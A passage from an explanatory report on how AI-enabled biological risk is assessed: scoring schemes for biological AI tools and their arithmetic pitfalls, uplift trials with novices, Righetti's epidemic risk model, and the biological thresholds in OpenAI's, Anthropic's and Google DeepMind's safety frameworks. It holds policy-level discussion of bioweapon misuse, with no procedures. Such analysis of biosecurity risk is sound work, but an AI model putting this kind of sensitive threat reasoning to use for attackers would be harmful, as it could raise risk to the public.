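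RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools almost as soon as they appear. A language model specialised in the field would then do a preliminary risk screening based on each tool's technical description, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important.

The weak point is the technical description, because developers usually describe what they built a tool for, and misuse may look quite different. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers had a drug-discovery model propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours. A language model given only the original description might have rated the drug-discovery model as harmless. Experts who see only the tools that the language model passes on won't discover what it missed, so they would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

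Tools also change after scoring. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, which would be a good reason to score it lower. Other researchers later retrained it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Zakaria adds that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and repeat the work. Two tools with low scores might deserve a higher score when an agent can use both. Continuous updating would help with retraining if RAND also scores the modified versions, but a scheme that rates tools one at a time will tend to miss combinations.

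RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. That caution is sensible, because developers would supply all the information themselves and could adjust their answers until they liked the result.

RAND describes the calculator's output as "calibrated", but nobody can check its estimates against a record of misuse, so RAND could calibrate it only against experts' ratings. Developers would learn roughly how a panel of experts would rate their tool, which is useful but is not a measurement of risk.

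### Scoring the user as well as the modification

The Global Risk Index gives each tool one rating, regardless of who uses it. In February 2026 Adeline Williams and colleagues at RAND published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, which presents a method for assessing the use of AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses. According to Marshall and colleagues, the method assesses both the actor's capacity and risk factors in the modification itself, such as whether it would change which species a virus can infect, help it evade immunity or make it spread more easily.

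Scoring the two separately is useful because risk, like uplift, depends on the actor. A difficult modification might be a serious concern if a well-equipped state laboratory attempted it, but almost no concern if a novice did. A single rating for the tool would hide that difference or depend on which user the reviewer had in mind.

This approach takes more work because reviewers have to score several kinds of actor for each modification. They also have to judge how to weigh capacity against biological danger, and need a rule for doing so. RAND's publications page for Adeline E. Williams also lists a 2025 tool for assessing research projects, including work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. RAND therefore now has separate schemes for AI tools, modifications and research.

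### Ranking capabilities and research projects

Many of the ideas in these schemes are older than the current AI tools. The National Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology rated about a dozen capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus or making existing bacteria more dangerous. Its committee considered four factors:

- how usable the technology is
- how well the result would work as a weapon
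- what expertise, resources and organisation an actor would need
- how well a government could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and limit the damage

The committee rated each capability on each factor in words, from low to high, and then ranked the capabilities by overall concern through discussion instead of a formula. This avoids false precision, but another committee with the same ratings could reach a different order, and nobody could identify the step where the two diverged. The committee also listed the bottlenecks that held each capability back and the developments that might remove them, so a later reader can check whether a bottleneck has been removed without repeating the whole exercise.

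Pannu and colleagues adapted this kind of thinking to AI models. They started from a 2024 US policy on research oversight, which lists nine experimental outcomes that make research a dual-use concern and four more for pathogens with pandemic potential. For each outcome, they described the capabilities an AI model would need to help bring it about. When they wrote in early 2025, only one of their example capabilities, generating viral variants that evade existing immunity, had been fully achieved and confirmed by experiment. They recommended testing models first for the capabilities linked to pandemics, because a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can harm only a limited number of people.

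Pannu and colleagues deliberately listed capabilities instead of particular pathogens, because a model could help with a dangerous modification of something that isn't on a list of pathogens. Such a list would be easier to apply, though, since a name is easier to recognise than a capability. They give no scores and say that until there are concrete ways to measure these capabilities, evaluations risk being "overly subjective and inconsistent". Manlangit and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the policy that Pannu and colleagues built on.

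The Dutch government's Dual-Use Quickscan is a web questionnaire for researchers who work with microorganisms. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office made it, and its 15 yes-or-no questions cover the organism, the knowledge and techniques involved, and the consequences of misuse. The result indicates whether a project has dual-use potential, and the researcher can take it to a biosafety or biosecurity adviser. Researchers can repeat the questionnaire as a project develops.

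Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but a long list of them can raise many false alarms. If a harmless project had a 5% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each of 15 questions, and the errors were independent, 54% of harmless projects would get at least one ($1 - 0.95^{15}$). An institution that investigated every "yes" would waste a lot of time, although a short conversation with an adviser takes much less time than a formal review. Mistaken "no" answers are harder to deal with, because the researchers answer the questions themselves. The Quickscan can help an honest scientist who hasn't thought about misuse, but it won't detect someone who lies.

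### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Scores on a scale such as 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they only give an order. A tool that scores 3 for harm is worse than one that scores 2, but the difference could be slight or enormous. Multiplying two scores treats them as quantities, as if a 4 were twice as much as a 2.

Suppose reviewers rate two hypothetical tools on the likelihood of misuse and the harm it would do, then multiply each tool's two ratings. Each extra point means a tenfold increase in likelihood or harm.

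| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 2 (1 in 100,000 a year) | 1 (1 in a million a year) |
| Harm score | 3 (1,000 deaths) | 5 (100,000 deaths) |
| Product of the scores | 6 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Tool A ranks higher, although the expected toll from tool B is ten times as large. Adding the scores would give 5 for tool A and 6 for tool B, which is the right order. Adding works here because every point stands for the same multiple. If $a$ is the likelihood score and $b$ the harm score, the expected number of deaths depends only on their sum:

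$$10^{a-7} \times 10^{b} = 10^{a+b-7}$$

But adding fails when the steps between levels are uneven. If a harm score of 5 meant 5,000 deaths and a 3 still meant 1,000, the expected toll from tool B would be 0.005 deaths a year, half that of tool A. With the same scores as before, multiplying would now rank the tools correctly and adding would not. Reviewers have to decide what each level stands for before they can choose a sensible formula, and by then they have done most of the work needed to estimate the risk directly.

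Two reasonable formulas can rank a pair of tools differently only if one tool is more capable and the other is easier to get. There are probably many such pairs, because the Global Risk Index found no correlation between capability and availability.

Adding ratings can also count the same advance more than once when the criteria overlap. Pannu and colleagues expect progress on their capabilities of concern to be correlated to some degree. If one advance in predicting the effects of mutations raised a tool's ratings for transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion by a point each, its total would rise by three points. A tool with one new, unrelated capability would gain only one point, even if that capability were more dangerous.

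Tools with the same score can also differ in risk because the levels are broad. If each level on the two scales covered a tenfold range, two such tools could differ in expected deaths by a factor of almost 100.

### Scores as a way to choose what to examine

Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and a rough ranking may be good enough for that. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tools, 20 are dangerous. A crude scoring scheme that flags 90% of the dangerous tools and 10% of the rest would flag 18 dangerous tools and 98 others. Reviewers would then examine 116 tools instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. A random selection of 116 tools would include about two.

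So a scheme can still work for triage despite the arithmetic problem. If two flagged tools are in the wrong order, reviewers only get to the more dangerous one a little later. The more serious mistake is to put a dangerous tool in the lowest band, where nobody may look at it again. Reviewers can guard against this by flagging any tool with a very high rating on one criterion, whatever its other ratings. This rule would catch tool B in the example above. It would also flag more harmless tools, but that is usually acceptable when the next step is only a closer look.

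This defence depends on somebody taking the closer look. If a government restricted every red tool without further testing, it would be using the score as a measure of risk, and the objections to multiplying and adding would fully apply. They would also apply to adding up scores to compare countries or to claim that total risk has doubled since last year.

### Checking whether a scheme works

A basic test is whether different reviewers give the same tool the same rating. Simple percentages of agreement can flatter a scheme, because reviewers who put most tools in the same band will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

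$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two reviewers independently sorted tools into the index's three bands, each using the index's proportions of 51%, 26% and 23%, they would agree on about 38% of tools by chance ($0.51^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.23^2$). If they actually agreed on 70%, kappa would be about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For triage, a disagreement between red and amber would matter less than one between red and the lowest band, because red and amber both lead to some follow-up, while a tool in the lowest band would not be examined at all.

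Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they have read the same papers. A stronger test is whether scores predict later findings. Evaluators could run detailed tests on tools from every band, without knowing their ratings, and check whether the red ones are more often capable of something dangerous. Testing only the red tools would show how many were false alarms but not how many dangerous tools the scheme had missed. Testing a small sample of the others would still leave that number uncertain. If evaluators tested ten of the index's 29 lowest-rated tools and found no problem, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as six dangerous tools among the 29. With so few tools, it would be better to test them all.

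Making a dangerous AI-designed sequence to check a score could cause the accident or leak that the scheme is supposed to help prevent. Pannu and colleagues describe US government interest in "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which researchers test the same ability on something harmless. Evaluators would have to show that success with the harmless version predicts success with the dangerous one, which they can't fully confirm without doing the experiment they want to avoid.

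An easier check is to compare old rankings with later evidence. In 2018 the Academies' committee ranked the creation of entirely new pathogens low, largely because nobody knew enough to design one. Eight years later, that ranking still fits the published evidence on human pathogens. But the AI-designed bacteriophages that Chan and colleagues describe suggest that lack of design knowledge is now a weaker obstacle.

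## Where the methods disagree and what they leave out

The methods described so far produced different results for the AI models of 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In the study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs greatly raised novices' scores on the same test. In the Active Site laboratory trial, however, LLMs did not raise the share of novices who finished the work.

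These results can all be right, because answering questions and growing cells are different skills. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratories. But anyone who wants a single estimate of risk has to combine them. The Active Site trial and Righetti's model of lone attackers are the easiest pair to combine, because Righetti defined his main threshold as the result of a laboratory trial.

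### The trial and the model's threshold

That threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 11% in the model. Active Site found completion rates of 6.6% without LLMs and 5.2% with them, and the upper limit of the 95% interval for the ratio was 2.62. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of more than ten points. The trial found no uplift, but on this calculation it did not exclude a rise as large as the threshold.

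But the calculation treats 6.6% as exact, although it rests on only five people. If 17% of such novices could finish with LLMs, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 600 trials. A ratio as high as 2.62 is plausible mainly if the true rate without LLMs was below 6.6%. The interval for the difference between the groups, which allows for uncertainty in both rates, has an upper limit of about seven points. So the trial is evidence against a ten-point rise, at least for these people, tasks and models.

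The effect on risk depends on how the trial's result is applied to the model, which has a starting rate of 1% rather than the trial's 6.6%. In the table, only the success rate of STEM graduates differs from the earlier hand calculation, which gave a baseline of 0.16% a year.

| What carries over from the trial's upper limit | STEM graduates' success in the model | Annual probability of an epidemic |
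|---|---|---|
| A rise of 10.7 points (the ratio applied to 6.6%) | 11.7% | 0.50% |
| A rise of seven points (the interval for the difference) | 8% | 0.38% |
| The ratio itself, 2.62 | 2.6% | 0.21% |

If LLMs mostly help people who were already close to succeeding, the ratio is the better guide, because fewer people come close to succeeding at a harder task. If LLMs instead remove an obstacle that stops nearly everyone, the percentage-point increase is more relevant. The trial can't distinguish these cases.

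Differences between the trial and the threshold matter more than the arithmetic. Righetti's threshold requires completing the whole process, which the trial did not test. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone online for help. The models in the trial are well over a year old, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the models of late 2026 cross the threshold.

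### Factors outside the estimates

No test of an AI system measures how many people would want to use it for an attack. DNA screening has a similar gap. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who moved to FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, describes how officials designing the screening rules asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They listed dangerous sequences to answer the first question but did much less about the second.

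Estimating intent from past cases could bias a risk estimate in either direction. Public records show about eight US incidents involving the toxin ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of intended attacks was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. A similar gap for epidemic agents would make his estimates far too low, but interest in a poison is weak evidence of willingness to start an epidemic. Intent also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, yet COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

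Leaving out trained people and teams probably makes estimates too low. The Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues both studied novices, and no comparable trial with trained biologists seems to have appeared by mid-2026. Righetti's model does include PhDs, but no trial supports his assumption that AI would double their success rate. The model also excludes groups of more than five, which might be able to use agents that don't spread between people. He cites a 1993 US government estimate that one very large attack on a city with such an agent could kill 130,000 to three million people, though it might require industrial-scale production.

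Leaving out state programmes also lowers the estimate of total risk. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons, nearly 600 times what Aum Shinrikyo spent on all its weapons of mass destruction. A programme of that size would gain little from a chatbot, so the omission probably lowers the estimate of total risk by more than it lowers the estimate of the risk that AI adds.

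Most estimates also assume a known virus or something like it, which makes the worst outcomes look less likely. Chan and colleagues discuss mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. These organisms might evade immune defences, and there is no historical death toll for anything like them. For more familiar agents, estimates could instead make the worst outcomes look too likely. Righetti took his death tolls from natural epidemics, but the forecasters he surveyed, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics killing more than 100 million people were far less likely than that record implies.

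Estimates that ignore improvements in defence are too high. Righetti assumes that the death toll of an epidemic stays the same when AI crosses the first two thresholds, as if AI helped attackers but not the people developing vaccines. Chan and colleagues note that researchers were already using protein language models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Defences would have to prevent six out of every seven deaths in such an epidemic to cancel the sevenfold rise in expected deaths. Faster vaccine design alone is unlikely to achieve that, and attackers can adapt to defences they know about. A smaller improvement would still lower the estimate, and it would also save lives in natural epidemics.

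Righetti's result leaves out other actors, so it is reasonable to treat it as a lower bound on the total risk, as he suggests, provided his estimate for lone attackers isn't too high.

Leaving out the benefits lost when governments or companies restrict research makes every restriction look more worthwhile than it is. It doesn't bias the risk estimate itself, because those benefits don't change the probability of an attack. For example, if a hypothetical restriction delayed by three months a treatment that would save 50,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to 12,500 deaths. That is slightly more than the 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's main scenario. A filter that blocks a few narrow topics is unlikely to cause such a delay, but a ban on a whole class of design tools might. Righetti compares the choice to car safety, where governments required seat belts instead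 of banning cars.

### Whether experts would become dangerous first

Critics often object that the novice trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so a model should help a malicious expert well before it helps a malicious beginner. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial before acting, trained people may already have had the same help for years. The historical cases offer some support, since Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an army scientist. Experts might also do more damage. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents let them test and refine far more designs than before.

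The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti's figures imply that, among people who could afford the equipment, nearly 1,500 lack a relevant PhD for every one who has one. On his inputs, doubling PhDs' success rate from 20% to 40% adds about as much risk as raising STEM graduates' rate from 1% to 5%. Even if every PhD could make a virus, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by one of them would be only about 0.6%. STEM graduates would reach the same figure at a success rate of about 19%, without becoming more willing to try.

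On these numbers, the objection is right about timing. People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks in the baseline, so an AI model that makes everyone slightly more capable adds most of its risk through them. Novice uplift is still worth measuring, because the largest possible increase in the number of capable people comes from novices.

The comparison also depends heavily on intent. Righetti assumes that capable PhDs are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as capable STEM graduates. If the two groups were equally likely to attempt one, doubling the PhDs' success rate would add no more risk than raising the STEM graduates' rate from 1% to 1.4%. The calculation also covers only the number of epidemics. If experts used AI to make something much deadlier than a novice could, their share of expected deaths would be larger than their share of attacks.

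There is little direct evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from LLMs. In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of LLMs on cell culture (p = 0.27). But all the participants were novices in the laboratory, so we can't infer much about experts from this result.

A crossover trial could measure uplift among trained biologists. Each person would do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half would use AI for the first task. Comparing people with themselves is especially useful for experts, whose skills vary much more than beginners' do. But what they learn in the first task may help them with the second. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each type of user and level of expertise, which would be more useful than choosing one group to represent all attackers.

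### Whether to use numbers at all

Specialists have long disputed whether quantitative risk assessment is suitable for terrorism. One objection is that a number looks precise even when it is mostly a guess. The ranges given by Righetti's reviewers typically spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the annual probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. A reader who sees only "2,000 deaths a year" cannot tell how wide these ranges are. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also said that uplift is hard to measure rigorously, and credible baselines are hard to set, because of uncertain biological data, differences between places and the role of tacit knowledge.

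Other critics think the evidence is too thin to justify the concern. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published at the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues examined four studies of whether LLMs help people plan an attack. One study did not compare LLMs with the internet, and none of the other three clearly showed a statistically significant effect. Those three all involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular fears lacked scientific support and that harm from AI was a future risk, but they called dismissing that risk irresponsible.

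Part of that assessment is now out of date, because trials with written and computer-based tasks have since found large gains. The paper also recommended concentrating on specialised biological models instead of all general-purpose ones, which is less convincing now that general-purpose agents can operate the specialised tools. Its argument about physical work has held up better, since the published laboratory trials have not shown a significant effect on completing a whole procedure. The paper also called for analysis of the entire route from intention to harm. Righetti's model covers that route, but it relies on expert judgement in many places where the paper called for data.

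Thin evidence justifies a wide range of risk estimates, including high values as well as low ones, and doesn't by itself show that the risk is low.

Defenders of quantification reply that people who refuse to give a number still act on an implicit one. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the harm that an AI model adds. A company that weighs its own cost against the harm to everyone and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the added harm were less than $2 billion a year. Righetti's estimate for his main scenario is about $100 billion. If the company wrote down its estimate too, both sides could see that they differed by a factor of at least 50 and look for the input responsible.

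Explicit estimates are also easier to correct than a warning that an attack is "increasingly plausible". An online version of Righetti's model lets readers replace his assumptions with their own. Because he published his inputs, readers can also notice that one has the wrong label and work out how much the mistake would matter.

This defence is more convincing for some inputs than for others. A new laboratory trial could correct the estimated success rate within a year or two, but public evidence about how many people would attempt an attack is unlikely to improve much. Meanwhile, a published figure may anchor the people meant to check it, as Righetti's may have anchored his reviewers.

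Semi-quantitative assessment, a middle position, combines rough numbers or bands with written reasons and a statement of how good the evidence is. Aven and Renn, two risk researchers whom Righetti cites, favour it for terrorism because attacks are rare. Righetti's own report partly follows this approach. For example, it describes the laboratory work as a hard step, and adds that experts agree on this only moderately and that the evidence is limited.

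Bands avoid false precision but can hide a large change in risk that doesn't cross a band's edge. Suppose one band runs from 0.1% to 1% a year and the next from 1% to 10%. Righetti's estimates of 0.15% without the AI advance and 1.05% with it would fall into different bands. His expert reviewers' median estimates tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but would stay in the same band, so an official who saw only the bands might think the reviewers expected AI to make no difference.

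Analysts can also quantify the better-known inputs without estimating intent. In the hand calculation, the annual probability rises from 0.16% to 1.1% when AI crosses the first two thresholds. If every group's attempt rate were ten times lower, it would rise from 0.016% to 0.11%, and if every rate were ten times higher, from 1.6% to 11%. The risk rises about sevenfold in all three cases. An analyst can therefore estimate how much AI multiplies the risk without knowing how many people would attempt an attack, as long as the groups' relative attempt rates and AI's effect on them are about right. Working out how many deaths a safeguard would prevent still requires an estimate of the number of attempts.

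## Thresholds that turn estimates into decisions

A risk threshold is a rule, fixed in advance, that names a level of capability or estimated risk and the action a company must take when a model reaches it, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. Companies need these rules because they can't wait for experts to agree on the annual probability of an epidemic before deciding whether to release a model.

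### Capability, uplift and estimated risk

A threshold can apply to what a model can do, how much it helps people, or the resulting risk, and each kind requires different evidence.

| Threshold set on | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model matches specialists on a troubleshooting test | Test scores for the model and for specialists |
| Uplift | AI raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by ten percentage points | A controlled trial against a stated alternative |
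| Estimated risk | AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic above 0.5% | Estimates of capability and uplift, and also of attackers' numbers, later obstacles and the likely harm |

Decision-makers ultimately care about risk, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites Koessler and colleagues' argument for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk. But estimates for rare events tend to span a broad range. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual probability of an epidemic, once AI crosses his two thresholds, runs from 0.15% to 13%. If the limit were 1%, a company could use the same analysis to argue that it was above or below the limit. A test score is much harder to dispute, and the company can obtain one before release without knowing anything about terrorists. Developers therefore mostly use capability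 as a proxy for risk, though Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect one.

Choosing a capability threshold still involves a judgement about acceptable risk, even if nobody states it. Righetti's model can make that judgement explicit. On his inputs, if AI raised STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the annual probability would be 0.47%. A government that accepted those inputs and would tolerate an annual probability of about 0.5% could therefore set its threshold at a rise of ten percentage points. It could then test for that rise instead of arguing about the probability.

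### The companies' biological thresholds

Three leading developers publish their thresholds, and two of them revised the biological ones in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, ending with version 3.4.

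| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives people with a basic relevant background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do catastrophic harm |
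| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical level: gives the same actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Most of these thresholds describe uplift, and Google DeepMind's critical level refers to expected harm, though people usually call them capability thresholds. The companies still rely heavily on tests of the model alone, and none of the companies gives a number for "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe scale" in these definitions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

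Small changes in a threshold's wording can matter a great deal. Until May 2026, CB-2 concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic (2026) said it changed the definition to track the threat more closely, and it regards the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a lot without replacing a world-leading specialist. In Anthropic's November exercise, most participants said they had needed Claude Mythos 5.2 to finish in time. This is fairly direct evidence that the model helps capable people, but only indirect evidence that it can replace a world-leading specialist.

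### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Companies often act before they have shown that a model crosses a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added safeguards such as automated monitors before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes this as a general practice. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has.

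Anthropic started from a similar position. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's evidence included the planning trials described earlier. By September 2026, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did reach CB-1. Reaching that threshold requires Anthropic to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights.

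Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each critical level, to allow for progress between assessments. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, because the model showed enough technical knowledge in some scenarios. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company requires a safety case before releasing it to the public.

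Acting on a failure to rule something out makes sense when the tests are imperfect, but it works less well once every new model passes them, because the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. According to TokenFeed, OpenAI now classes even GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, as High in biology. The important question is then whether the safeguards are good enough, and the rules for judging that are vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy OpenAI's standard for misuse safeguards.

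The higher thresholds don't necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI's policy at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity, where the same policy applies. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused internal work that didn't meet the new standards. A biological finding could lead to a longer halt, since a software update can't protect people against a pathogen, but the policy doesn't guarantee one.

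### What rivals do

All three companies take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind counts a release as less risky if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. At CB-1 it expects to meet both standards. At CB-2 it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends a much more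 demanding standard for the industry at that level, under which developers should make a strong case that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

One company acting alone achieves little by withholding a model if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But suppose five companies offer equally helpful models, which together add 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. Withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to the other four. If all five companies keep their models available for that reason, the full 0.5 points remain.

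The choice of baseline partly keeps rivals' releases from affecting the thresholds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore can't make a model appear to fall below the threshold, though it can affect what the company decides to do next.

### Converting expected deaths into money

Righetti tried to connect a risk estimate to one of these frameworks. In his main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life and derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $830 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8.3 million to prevent one expected death.

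The total depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. At $13 million, close to what the US Department of Transportation uses, the loss would be $156 billion. At $2 million, which might better suit a worldwide death toll that includes poorer countries, it would be $24 billion.

Righetti concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Strictly, $100 billion falls short of the economic threshold, but 12,000 deaths would meet the casualty threshold without converting deaths to dollars. Using the rough means reconstructed earlier instead of his medians would raise the estimate to about 50,000 to 70,000 deaths, or more than $400 billion at Righetti's value per death.

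The harder problem is that 12,000 is an annual average, whereas the definition may refer to a single event. The 2025 framework doesn't specify which. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses "arising from a single incident". In Righetti's scenario, most years have no deaths from such attacks, but a rare epidemic kills millions.

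The two readings can give opposite answers. In a hypothetical comparison, one AI system leads to 300 small attacks a year that kill 40 people each, and another creates a 0.5% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.4 million. Both cause 12,000 expected deaths a year. Both are severe when judged by annual losses, but only the second is severe when judged by single incidents, because 40 deaths is below even the lower legal figure. Under the single-incident reading, a one-in-a-billion annual chance of a million deaths also involves a severe event, although the expected toll is one death every thousand years.

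An expected annual loss can't show whether a scenario fits a definition based on single events. Any epidemic in Righetti's model would fit the definition, in both the baseline and the AI scenario, because he counts only those with more than 10,000 deaths. The definition sets how bad an event has to be, but a company also needs to decide how likely it will allow such an event to become. The annual loss is useful for comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it.

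### Combining probability and impact

The UK government's National Risk Register rates impact and likelihood separately and places each risk on a grid. Impact has five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and more than 1,000 deaths counts as catastrophic. The likelihood of a reasonable worst case falls into one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. For malicious risks, this is the likelihood over the next two years.

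Righetti says that crossing his thresholds would move lone-attacker epidemics into a more concerning category in such frameworks. Over two years, his baseline of 0.15% a year becomes 0.3%, which is in the second band, and his figure with AI, 1.05% a year, becomes 2.1%, which is in the third. The impact level would probably stay the same with or without AI, because the UK's share by population of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would be about 20,000 deaths, far above the catastrophic threshold.

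The move by one band looks less decisive with the uncertainty included, because Righetti's interval with AI runs from 0.3% to 24% over two years and covers the second, third and fourth bands. Officials use the grid to compare risks, but a risk's place on it doesn't oblige anyone to act. They still have to decide which combinations of probability and impact are unacceptable.

In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended that developers and governments map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes against their severity, compare each model with a suitable base case, and involve outside groups in setting risk thresholds. They preferred setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to waiting for better data, and advised erring on the side of safety.

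They also recommended a margin of safety. Suppose a ten-point rise in novices' success is intolerable, and a trial can measure the rise to within seven points either way. A company that waits for a measured rise of ten points will miss about half of the models that are exactly at the limit. If it acts at a measured rise of three points, it will miss only about one in 40, but it will also restrict some models whose true effect is well below ten points.

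### If-then rules for biological tools

The companies' frameworks cover their own general-purpose models, not the many specialised biological tools that universities release. Berke, Haydon and colleagues at RAND proposed an "if-then" framework for such tools in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (8 December 2026). They argue that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in these technologies, and that existing rules can't respond to a hazardous new capability in near real time. Their framework gives each hazardous capability a risk threshold and policy responses, including steps officials can take before the capability arrives.

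An if-then rule of this kind might require developers to give only vetted researchers access to a tool if independent tests show that it can reliably predict which changes would help a virus evade existing immunity. This example is invented, not one of RAND's. Preparation would include agreeing on a harmless proxy test, choosing who runs it and setting up the vetting system. Without that work, officials might need a year to carry out a response they had supposedly already agreed on.

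Most of the tools rated red in the Global Risk Index are fully open source, and limiting access won't work for a tool that people have already downloaded. For those tools, a useful threshold has to trigger measures that work without a recall, such as better DNA screening or faster vaccine development. It also needs a reliable test of whether a tool has crossed it, which Pannu and colleagues found lacking in 2025.

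### When it pays to act

No threshold avoids both kinds of error. If a company acts too early, it loses the benefits of a harmless model, and if it acts too late, people may die. The figures in this invented example are the cost of each mistake relative to the right decision, in billions of dollars over two years.

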